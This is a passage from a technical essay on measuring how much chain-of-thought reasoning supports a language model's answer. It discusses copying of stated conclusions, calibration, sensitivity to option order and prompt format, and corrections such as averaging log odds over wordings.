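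For such cases Zhou and colleagues offer a more efficient method, developed for training. A second model takes a correct answer and generates reasoning likely to lead to it. They weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second one. With exact weights the average is still unbiased, but over thousands of tokens the weights vary enormously, so the researchers replace them with a per-token average. This makes training more stable but introduces some bias. The bias is reasonable to accept in training, but it undermines the method as a way of measuring a prior.

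The amount of computation grows quickly if every step is scored. Ten steps require an average at eleven points, so 16 continuations per point mean 176 runs of the model, compared with eleven forced answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used 16 continuations per point, and their experiments took on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours even though they measured only at intervals. Doubling the number to 32 for four models on 100 questions changed their correlations by up to 0.09 but did not change the overall pattern.

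A more basic objection is that the marginal answer probability may be the wrong baseline. Suppose that a model asked for 17 × 24 always writes out the same correct working and then gives 408 a probability of 0.99, but gives it only 0.05 without working. Because the working never varies, the marginal answer probability is also 0.99, and the working scores zero even though the model could not have found the answer without it. Zero is the correct score for a coherent reasoner, but a researcher who wants to know what the working contributed will be more interested in the rise from 0.05 to 0.99.

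Both comparisons are legitimate if they are kept separate. In the San José example, the rise from 0.30 to 0.70 is the effect of letting the model reason at all, including any effect of forcing an immediate answer. The rise from 0.70 to 0.90 is the effect of this particular reasoning compared with what the model would usually write. Only the second rise is a confirmation score within a single probability model.

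## What the answer probability measures once the reasoning has stated the answer

Even with a better prior, the posterior can be close to one for an answer that the reasoning does not justify. A model's reasoning usually ends by stating an answer. When a researcher then asks for the final answer, the model only has to repeat what it has already written, so it gives that answer a probability close to one whether or not the earlier steps support it.

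### From a stated conclusion to a probability near one

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a set of algebra word problems. In an invented population, 30% of people own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to find what percentage of the whole population has at least four. It multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2% and writes that the correct answer is choice D. The researchers prompt it for the most likely answer only after it has written this, and then read the probabilities of the answer letters.

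Before the reasoning, the model has to work out the answer in order to predict it. Once the text says "the correct answer is D", the model can predict D from that sentence, because people who write it nearly always go on to answer D. A good text predictor should therefore give D a probability close to one, whether or not the calculation is right.

In another version of the example, the researchers inserted a mistake, changing 24% to 20%, and let the model continue. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then wrote that the correct answer was therefore C, 4.67%, and answered C. The calculation does not support C (D is closer to 6%), but the model had already stated C in the sentence before its answer.

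The earlier multiplication example shows the effect on the measures. Asked for 17 × 24 directly, the model gives 408 a probability of 0.05. Suppose it also gives 418 a probability of 0.01. One piece of reasoning is "Twenty 17s are 340 and four 17s are 68, so the answer is 408." Another is "This is a standard multiplication, so the answer is 408." A third is the same bare assertion with 418 instead of 408.

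| Reasoning | Before | After | Difference | Log ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid working, 408 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 2.99 | 7.54 |
| Bare assertion, 408 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.98 | 6.84 |
| Bare assertion, 418 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 4.58 | 8.49 |

The difference and the log ratio barely distinguish the valid working from the bare assertion of 408. The weight of evidence separates them only because it magnifies small differences between probabilities near one. The gap of 0.7 nats comes from the difference between assigning 1% and 2% to all other continuations.

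The assertion of the wrong answer gets the highest score on every measure. Once the answer probability is close to one, the difference and the log ratio are both near their upper limits. Those limits depend only on how improbable the answer was beforehand, so the reasoning hardly affects either score.

The assertion practically settles that the model will answer 418, but it is almost no evidence that 17 × 24 is 418.

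The model's uncertainty now lies in which reasoning it writes. If every piece of reasoning ends with a definite answer that the model repeats, each answer probability is close to 0 or 1, and the marginal answer probability is the share of reasoning that ends with that answer. A model that concludes 408 in 60 of 100 runs is unsure, but the answer probability from any single run would not show it.

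### Right and wrong conclusions

If this explanation is correct, reasoning should raise the probability of wrong answers about as much as that of right ones. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call the effect implicit answer conditioning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they tracked the probability of each run's final answer as the model reasoned through mathematical questions from MathVista. This probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong.

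They also looked at how often the final answer appears in the reasoning. On questions that require general knowledge about a picture (OK-VQA), answers that appeared more often had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. They found the same pattern across their datasets and models. This is a correlation, and a model might mention an answer more often because it was already likely to give that answer. But the length of the reasoning does not explain the correlation, since longer reasoning went with lower answer probabilities.

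In a small experiment on 200 MathVista questions, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer repeatedly with all its earlier reasoning and answers in context. The log-probability of the answer was clearly below zero in the first round, then rose to nearly zero (a probability of nearly one) after that single round and stayed there. The researchers attribute the rise to the model repeating itself, not to any gain in accuracy, although they plot only the log-probabilities. Under a confirmation measure, the second round would count as further support for the answer, even if the model had only repeated itself.

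Such high probabilities harm calibration. If a model gave every answer a probability of 0.99 and got 70% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.29. Welch and colleagues compared the ECE with and without reasoning in 16 combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning raised the answer probability's ECE in 13 of them, and the average rose from 0.25 to 0.32. The worst case was InternVL3-9B on a set of expert-level questions, where the ECE rose from 0.168 to 0.468 while accuracy stayed between 29% and 30%.

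By contrast, reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between runs in all 16 combinations, and the average ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.24. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and measured confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. This share tends to slightly overestimate that answer's marginal probability, because they chose the answer after seeing the sample.

How well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones changed in the same way. On an index where 0 means a random ranking and 1 a perfect one, the score for Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probability on MathVista fell from 0.43 without reasoning to 0.22 with it, although the model's accuracy rose from 64% to 70%. The score for agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.68. One would expect this if the remaining uncertainty lies in the choice of reasoning.

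### When the probability rises

Lanham and colleagues introduced a method called "early answering" to find where in the reasoning the answer becomes fixed. They collected 100 pieces of reasoning per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, cut the text off after each sentence, made the model answer, and counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full text. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, so most of the reasoning on the science questions came after the answer was settled.

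An answer's dependence on the reasoning did not show that the reasoning was good. Answers to LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest dependence, but reasoning improved accuracy there by only one percentage point. A late change of answer is also hard to interpret. On the algebra problems, the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two sentences of the reasoning. It may have needed the whole calculation, or only the sentence that names the option.

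Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the method to three newer reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence they closed the reasoning, added a phrase that introduces the final answer, and recorded the model's answer and its confidence. They set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after all of it. If these are 0.10 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.50. They counted the model as having no guess yet if its confidence was below the threshold, a final guess if it was above and the answer matched the one given at the end, and an intermediate guess if it was above and the answer differed. They report that moving the threshold to anywhere between 30% and 70% of the gap changed the number of intermediate guesses but not their conclusions.

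The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest single rise in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, this rise was a median of 4.6 times the next largest across 3,119 pieces of reasoning. Gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In every case the researchers kept, confidence stayed above the threshold from then on.

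These figures exclude questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and reasoning that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every remaining case therefore contains a large rise in confidence, but the selection doesn't require that rise to happen in one sentence. Reasoning also helped in all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about how the model settles on wrong answers.

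Scalena and colleagues also excluded cases in which different answers begin with the same token. If the final answer is 49 and its first token is "4", a model about to write 420 will seem to give 49 a high probability. This exclusion removed about 9% of cases, but 57% for Gemma on one mathematics set. Their definition of confidence is unclear, because the main text uses the probability of the most likely next token, whichever answer it begins, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Neither of these is the probability of the whole answer when the answer is longer than one token.

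They also altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the reasoning, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the full text and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The researchers call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But the model changed its answer in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were altered, so the later reasoning can still affect it.

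A step-by-step confirmation score therefore gives most of the credit to the sentence that states the answer and almost none to the sentences after it, including those that check the answer. A check that could have exposed an error but didn't is a good reason to trust the answer, but it scores close to zero because the answer's probability is already close to 1.

### The model's leaning before it reasons

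Before it writes any reasoning, a model often already favours the answer that the reasoning will state, and this preference affects what it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this preference using the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question when it answers without reasoning. They took lower entropy in these probabilities to mean a stronger preference. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and studied Mistral-7B on common-sense questions most closely.

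When Mistral-7B strongly favoured an option before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, explained that option more and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to end at that option and to state an explicit conclusion, which pushes the answer probability towards 1. These correlations are between averages over groups of similar questions, and they look stronger than correlations between single questions. Easy questions might produce both a strong initial preference and short reasoning.

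This selectivity affects how strong the reasoning is as evidence for the truth. Suppose a model writes persuasive reasoning for its favourite answer 95% of the time when that answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Such reasoning then supports the answer being right with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 (0.05 nats on a log scale), even if the answer probability rises from 0.30 to 0.99.

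The leaning also affects how a model uses reasoning. When the leaning was strong, how informative the reasoning was for the answer depended less on whether it was relevant or stated a conclusion. Wan and colleagues then gave each of two models reasoning written by the other. They chose questions where the receiving model's direct answer differed from the conclusion of the reasoning, and where they judged the reasoning sufficient to answer the question. On common-sense questions, Mistral-7B adopted OLMo2-7B's conclusion 83% of the time when its own leaning was weak, but only 51% when it was strong. On questions about social situations, the figures were 70% and 38%.

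So a stated conclusion does not always override a model's earlier preference, at least when a small model reads reasoning it didn't write. But these exceptions don't make the answer probability a better measure of soundness, because a low probability after good reasoning may reflect that earlier preference. And when a model reads its own reasoning, its earlier preference usually matches the conclusion.

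### Choosing between candidate answers

The answer probability can still be useful for choosing between several attempts at the same question. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, sample several pieces of reasoning and select the one with the highest value of

ln P(C | Q) + ln P(A | Q, C)

The first term, "reasoning confidence", is the log-probability of the reasoning C given the question Q. The second, "answer confidence", is the log of the answer probability, measured after adding an instruction to give the final answer. With six samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, this selected a correct answer 53.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a majority vote.

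Both terms were related to correctness. The researchers divided the samples at the median of each term and found these accuracies:

| | Low reasoning confidence | High reasoning confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low answer confidence | 31.6% | 62.2% |
| High answer confidence | 39.0% | 71.7% |

Accuracy is 7 to 10 points higher when answer confidence is high, and 31 to 33 points higher when reasoning confidence is high. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-14B, each additional nat of answer confidence roughly doubled the odds that the answer was correct. Answer confidence therefore still carries information about correctness after the model has written out its reasoning.

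This is compatible with the copying explanation, because runs differ in how clearly they conclude. If a run contradicts itself or leaves two answers open at the end, the model will assign a lower probability to the answer it repeats, and such runs are probably wrong more often. Leang and colleagues assign an answer confidence of −10 to runs that produce no answer. These runs cannot be correct, so they contribute to the relationship between confidence and correctness.

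Answer confidence alone gave mixed results. In the Llama example it scored 49.3%, while reasoning confidence alone scored 53.1%, almost as much as the two combined. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a hard mathematics competition, selecting answers by answer confidence was correct 50.0% of the time, hardly better than the samples' average of 49.4%. But for Qwen3-32B on graduate-level science questions, answer confidence scored 51.9%, five points above the combined score.

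Leang and colleagues also let one model write the reasoning and another measure the answer confidence. Accuracy hardly changed, even when the second model was much smaller. They conclude that answer confidence is a portable measure of whether the reasoning logically entails its conclusion. But copying would produce the same result, because they prompt the model to end its reasoning with a line that gives the final answer, and even a small model can repeat that line. The reasoning term, a sum over every token of a long text, can also dominate the score, so a change in the answer term may have little effect on which candidate scores highest.

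The length of the reasoning may also explain part of the success. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) examined a related score, DeepConf. To compute it, one measures how concentrated the model's prediction is at each token of the reasoning, averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average. Mallappa sampled 16 pieces of reasoning for each of 500 mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and calculated how often a correct piece outranked an incorrect one for the same problem.

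| Ranking | Competition problems | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

A value of 0.5 is chance level, so the confidence score carried no detectable information beyond length. The score tracks length partly because confidence drifts slowly over the text, and a longer text has more opportunities to reach a low point. When Mallappa extended the measured part of the same competition texts from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the score fell by 0.74. With the tokens shuffled, which removes the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

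The audit covers one small model and does not test the answer probability. It is more relevant to reasoning confidence, which adds up negative numbers and so also favours short texts. When Leang and colleagues divided reasoning confidence by the number of tokens, the adjusted version did better in 20 of 40 comparisons, so a preference for short reasoning cannot explain all of the method's success. The answer probability also varies with length, since Welch and colleagues found lower values after longer reasoning. Anyone who uses it to select answers should check that it does better than picking the answer with the shortest reasoning.

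### Partial remedies

The most obvious correction is to measure the answer probability after deleting the sentence that states the conclusion. The closest evidence comes from Welch and colleagues, who masked every exact mention of the final answer in the reasoning and measured the same answer's probability again. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the general-knowledge questions, this raised the ranking index from 0.14 to 0.48, close to its value of 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the mentions themselves caused much of the drop.

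The correction worked less well on MathVista. Masking the answer raised the index from 0.12 to 0.20, far below the 0.52 without reasoning, and random masking lowered it to −0.03. In mathematics, the final answer is often also the result of a step, so deleting it removes part of the argument. Leaving the working for that step in place does not help, because a text can make its conclusion obvious without stating it. After "Twenty 17s are 340 and four 17s are 68", the model only has to add two numbers. The answer probability then reflects both the reasoning in the text and the model's own ability to complete it.

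Scoring each step separately shows where the probability rises. If most of the gain comes from "so the answer is 408", a researcher can give that step less credit. But the log-ratio gains of all the steps still add up to the same inflated total, so the method only divides it among them. It also does not show whether a sentence caused a large rise by deriving the answer or by stating it, and many sentences do both.

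A more direct control is to compare the reasoning with a text that states the same answer without support. Write C for the reasoning and C₀ for the bare assertion. The score is

ln P(A | Q, C) − ln P(A | Q, C₀)

The direct-answer probability is not in this formula, so an error in the prior cannot affect the score. For the two texts that end with 408, the score is ln (0.99/0.98) = 0.01 nats, so nearly all of the original 2.99 nats could have come from stating the answer. This does not show that the working is worthless, because both probabilities are so close to one that they could hardly differ.

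Deleting the conclusion from both texts lets the answer's probability differ more between them. Suppose 408 then has a probability of 0.90 after the working and 0.06 after "This is a standard multiplication". The score rises to ln 15, or 2.71 nats, and now depends on the part of the text that could support the answer. It also helps to test a text that asserts a rival answer. If the model gives 418 a probability of 0.98 after a statement that the answer is 418, it will repeat almost any stated answer, so a high probability after a stated conclusion means little.

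Even the combined comparison cannot distinguish sound reasoning from reasoning that is only coherent. "Twenty 17s are 350 and four 17s are 68" supports 418 just as well as the correct working supports 408, because a model that relies on the stated products will add them. Detecting the error requires checking the steps themselves. The comparison also depends on how the researcher words the assertion. "The answer is 408" and "It might be 408" could give very different baselines, so the researcher should test several wordings and not interpret a score smaller than the spread between them.

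## How prompt wording and format move the answer probability

Every answer probability depends on the exact text of the prompt, including the wording of any control sentence and details that have no bearing on the question, such as the punctuation around the answer options.

### Why equivalent prompts give different probabilities

A confirmation measure gives the same value for equivalent wordings, but a language model's probabilities depend on the exact string. "What is the capital of Costa Rica?" and "capital of costa rica??" are the same question, but they appear in different kinds of text and get different kinds of replies. A perfect predictor of text could therefore give "San José" a different probability after each, so some sensitivity to wording is correct for text prediction.

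Imperfect learning also makes answer probabilities sensitive to prompt wording. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) examined language models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that they moved equivalent prompts apart in their internal representations, whereas image classifiers tend to move pictures of the same class closer together. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the distance between two equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. To a first approximation, the difference in an answer's log-probability cannot exceed this distance multiplied by the steepness of the model's output, so a large distance permits a large difference but does not guarantee one. Forcing the two representations to coincide at one layer reduced the sensitivity.

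The prompt features that most affect confirmation scores are the template (the fixed text around the question), the order and labels of the options, the phrase that introduces the answer, and how the prompt presents evidence. A separate problem is that an answer's probability is divided among its possible wordings.

In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) measured how much a response's log-probability per token changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the one that produced it. They tested eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice exam questions, a new template changed the log-probability by 0.81 to 1.67 nats on average, while a paraphrase changed it by less than 0.2 nats in seven of the eight models. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases usually mattered more than templates. An increase of 1.10 nats triples the probability of a one-token answer,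 as the reasoning does in the San José example.

Option order alone can decide the answer. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the model Phi-3-mini is asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It picks option A in all four orders of the options, so it is right only when "heat" comes first. When "heat" is at B, C or D, it gets 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability on the options, respectively, and the option at A gets the rest.

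Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found that models of all kinds favored certain option letters or positions. Moving every correct answer to A raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on exam questions from 53% to 68%, while moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41%. They attribute most of the effect to the letters themselves, because removing the letters usually reduced it while shuffling them did not.

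### A format preference as a constant in the log odds

The simplest model of a stable preference is that a format multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed factor, which adds a constant b to the log odds:

observed log odds = log odds without the preference + b

If a format doubles the odds of "San José", b is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The effect on the scores depends on whether this preference is present in both conditions or only one.

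| Format doubles the odds | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference | Log ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither condition | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| In both conditions | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 3.04 |
| Only without reasoning | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.35 |
| Only with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 3.74 |

In the second row, the constant appears in both log odds and cancels in their difference, so the weight of evidence stays at 3.04. The log ratio falls by a third because the answer starts from a higher probability and has less room to rise. This is a strong reason to use the weight of evidence rather than the log ratio whenever a researcher suspects a stable preference.

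Zheng and colleagues base their correction on the same model. They assume that a letter's probability is proportional to the language model's bias towards that letter multiplied by its underlying probability for the option the letter labels. The log ratio of two letters' probabilities is then the log odds between the two options plus a constant. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Calibrate Before Use*, that GPT-3's biases typically shift its whole output distribution. With one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-3 ranked the reviews well, but its log odds were shifted so far towards "Positive" that raising the decision threshold from 0.50 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

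With three or more options, a constant format preference for one option cancels exactly only in the pairwise log odds. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 before the reasoning and 0.90, 0.10 and 0 after it. If the format doubles the weight of B relative to A and C both before and after the reasoning, the weight of evidence for A against the other two options combined drops from 3.04 to 2.76 nats. The log odds of A against B change by 2.35 nats with or without the preference.

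The last two rows of the table are the more realistic ones, since a prompt with reasoning usually differs from a direct one in its instructions, its length and the phrase before the answer. If the constants are b₀ without reasoning and b₁ with it, then

measured weight of evidence = weight without the preference + (b₁ − b₀)

Reasoning that had no effect at all would score 0.69 nats if the preference existed only in the prompt with reasoning.

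Some evidence suggests that the constants do differ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much an option's position influenced the choices of four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and fell from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3. If these figures are constants in the log odds, as is usual in choice models of this kind, the change for Llama is 2.46 nats, most of the 3.04 nats in the example. Choices also became more deterministic with reasoning, which may have enlarged the estimates but cannot explain why Qwen's changed sign. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar reversal without reasoning. LLaMA-30B avoided the letter C at first, but favoured it after they added five worked examples to the prompt.

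A researcher can reduce the risk by keeping the options, their order and the final phrase the same in both conditions. The constants may still differ, because the reasoning makes one context longer than the other.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

In an early measurement, Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters the same four worked examples in different orders, and its accuracy on film reviews ranged from 54% to 93%. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only separators, spacing, capital letters and the style of numbering. They scored most answers by checking whether the correct option had the highest probability among the valid ones. Across 53 tasks with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and the worst format was 7.5 points of accuracy,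 and the largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. A format that suited one model often did not suit another.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, causes much of the measured sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, they compared log-likelihood scoring with letting the model answer freely and having a second model judge the answer. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper also reports a range of 0.17 for the judged results, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint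 for 0.017. The average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates was 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

Rigid answer matching had a similar effect on open-ended questions, where it rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. On mathematics problems, a matching program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge.

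These results count in the models' favor, but they do not justify using log-probabilities in confirmation measures, because a confirmation score depends on the quantity that Hua and colleagues found unstable. A model may be ready to write "The correct choice is (B)" and still give the bare letter "B" a low probability as its next token. With at least one template, Gemma's accuracy was 0.25, which is chance level for four options, so the ranking of its options carried no useful information about an answer that the model could give when it replied freely.

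A judge also checks only whether an answer is right. If a new template raises the correct answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.95, the log odds rise by 2.54 nats, but judged accuracy does not change because the correct answer was already the most probable. Chatterjee and colleagues make the same point by including variation in log-likelihood in their index even when every prompt produces the same response.

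The judge does not remove all variation either. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73% of these questions the answer was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On the hardest science questions the figure was 52%. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews the literature, concludes that sensitivity to prompts does not disappear with scale, and cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Most of this evidence comes from models now several generations old, and current ones may be less sensitive. To find out, a researcher has to measure the log-probabilities of the model in question, because stable accuracy does not show that the probabilities are stable.

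### The same evidence as a record and as a summary

One can often doubt whether two prompts really contain the same information. Coin tosses remove the doubt. If a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails contain everything relevant in the full sequence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, the researchers give a model the earlier tosses either as a written-out record or as a summary of the counts. They then add m new tosses and obtain the model's estimate of the probability of heads. Over many such cases they fit

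estimate = c + a × (share of heads in the old tosses) + S × (share of heads in the new tosses)

The weight of the old evidence, measured in new tosses, is w = m × a / S. An ideal observer with no initial preference who has seen 64 tosses and then sees m = 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. A constant preference for one answer changes only c, so it cannot make w wrong. If a model pulls all its estimates towards 0.5, a and S shrink by the same factor and w does not change.

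The study covers nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, using token probabilities to estimate the beliefs of the six smaller models and sampled answers for the three largest. Across the models, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when presented as a record and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. The count also changed with the question asked, though an ideal observer would answer from the same belief either way. For the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses counted as 9 when the prompt asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and as 25 when it asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

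Such differences change how strongly new evidence seems to confirm a hypothesis. When Qwen3.8-27B answered directly about the next toss, the record counted as 28 tosses and the summary as 107. Suppose half of the old tosses were heads and 12 of 16 new ones are heads. An observer who gave the old evidence these weights would raise the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.59 after the record, but only to 0.53 after the summary. The 16 new tosses would have a weight of evidence of 0.35 nats after the record and 0.13 after the summary, compared with the correct value of 0.20.

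After reasoning, both forms counted as close to 64, because the three models that reasoned nearly always wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the estimate from the total. The estimate depended on the written count even when that count was wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the answer, it followed its own count.

The improvement did not extend to evidence without a count. When the prompt reported a source's claim about the coin, the models reasoned by different rules and gave the claim as much weight as 3 to 9 tosses. The results also come from numbers the models stated after reasoning, so they do not show that an answer's token probability would improve in the same way.

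Among proprietary models with reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave both the summary and the record the weight of 58 to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the record. Current models can therefore weight the two forms nearly equally even in direct answers, though not all do. No single constant corrects the error, because some models gave the summary too much weight and others too little.

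### Subtracting the preference

If a prompt shifts the log odds by a roughly constant amount, one can try to measure that shift. Zhao and colleagues replace the input with one that has no content, such as "N/A". In their film-review example, GPT-3 gave this input a 61.8% probability of being "Positive", when an unbiased model would give 50%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. With two labels, this subtracts ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48 nats, from the log odds of "Positive".

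Subtracting 0.48 nats from both the prior and the posterior does not change the weight of evidence. The correction helps this measure only if the researcher estimates the constant separately for the direct prompt and the prompt with reasoning. That is difficult because reasoning has no obvious content-free equivalent, and a page of filler text may not produce the same preference as a page of argument.

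Empty inputs can also be misleading. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that when the task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another text, filling in "N/A" for both pushed the model towards "yes", probably because the two strings match. They propose averaging the model's scores for each label over a batch of real inputs and subtracting the averages. This works for both the direct prompt and the prompt with reasoning. However, it treats every common tendency as a bias, so if "yes" is the correct answer to most questions in the batch, it subtracts part of the model's knowledge. For option letters, placing the correct answers at random avoids this problem.

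Rotating the options is more direct. If each option appears once next to each letter, the letter preferences cancel in the average log odds. Zheng and colleagues rotate the options for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, to estimate these preferences, and then subtract them from the log odds for the rest. Estimates from one subject worked reasonably well on others, with some loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that rotating the options is the only workable remedy for commercial models that return text without probabilities.

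Reasoning complicates the rotation, because reasoning that ends with "so the answer is B" supports a different option each time the order changes. The reasoning should therefore refer to the options by their content, and the researcher should add the letters only afterwards. Generating new reasoning for every order would also avoid the conflict, but the score would then cover several pieces of reasoning instead of one.

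### Averaging over wordings

Prompt features such as the template have no natural opposite that would cancel their effect, so researchers average over several wordings. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. They sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases, and used the variation among the answers to measure uncertainty. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a wrong answer comes with more uncertainty than a right one, where 50 is chance.

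| Model and questions | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, but it closed about half of the gap between the chat model and the base model. With two paraphrases, wording accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's (38% against 34% on TriviaQA, and 32% against 26% on Natural Questions). Cox and colleagues conclude that further training made the model more dependent on exact wording. The comparison covers only one pair of models. They call the measure in the table calibration, but it tests only how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones.

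One approach defines the model's answer to the meaning of a question as the average of its probabilities over all wordings, assuming each wording is equally likely. Averaging probabilities can distort a confirmation score. Suppose the only options are "San José" and one rival, and a strong preference for the letter A multiplies the odds of the option labeled A by ten.

| | "San José" at A | "San José" at B | Average probability | Probability from average log odds |
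|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| With reasoning | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Averaging the log odds recovers the original probabilities of 0.30 and 0.90, and therefore the original weight of evidence of 3.04 nats. Averaging the probabilities gives only 1.30 nats, because it pulls both values towards 0.5. When Zheng and colleagues averaged probabilities over option orders, the models' distributions flattened in this way, and even some confident predictions changed.

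Averaging log odds therefore works better for removing a stable preference from a weight of evidence. Averaging probabilities is right for predicting how often the model will give an answer when users phrase the question in various ways. It also preserves the rule that the average posterior equals the prior, which averaging log odds generally breaks.

A single extreme value can distort an average of log odds. If four wordings give an answer a probability of 0.5 and a fifth gives it one in a million, perhaps because the fifth makes a different answer format more likely, the average log odds correspond to a probability of only 0.06, while the average probability is 0.40. In such cases it is safer to use a median and to check how much probability the valid answers receive in total. *Same Answer, Different Future* does not interpret a result if the valid answers together receive a probability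 below 0.3.

Averaging over wordings does not remove a preference that they all share, and it hides how much the results vary between them. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of results over plausible formats. For confirmation scores, the researcher should calculate the weight of evidence within each wording, using the same template with and without the reasoning, and then report the median and range. A preference that is the same with and without the reasoning then cancels, even if it differs between templates. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same picture as more than 100 on one benchmark, so a small set may be enough. If the probabilities vary between templates but the weight of evidence stays near, say, 3 nats, it is reasonable to treat the preference as constant within each template, and the score is usable. If the weight ranges from 1 to 5 nats,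 the effect of the reasoning depends on the format, and a score from one template means little.

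## How different wordings of one answer divide its probability

Even with a fixed prompt, a model can spread its probability for one answer over many strings. Asked what a programmer works on, it might write "computer", "PC" or "a desktop computer". The probabilities of all possible strings sum to one, so the more probability "PC" gets, the less is left for "computer". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. A surface form is one wording of an answer. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 is asked to name the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

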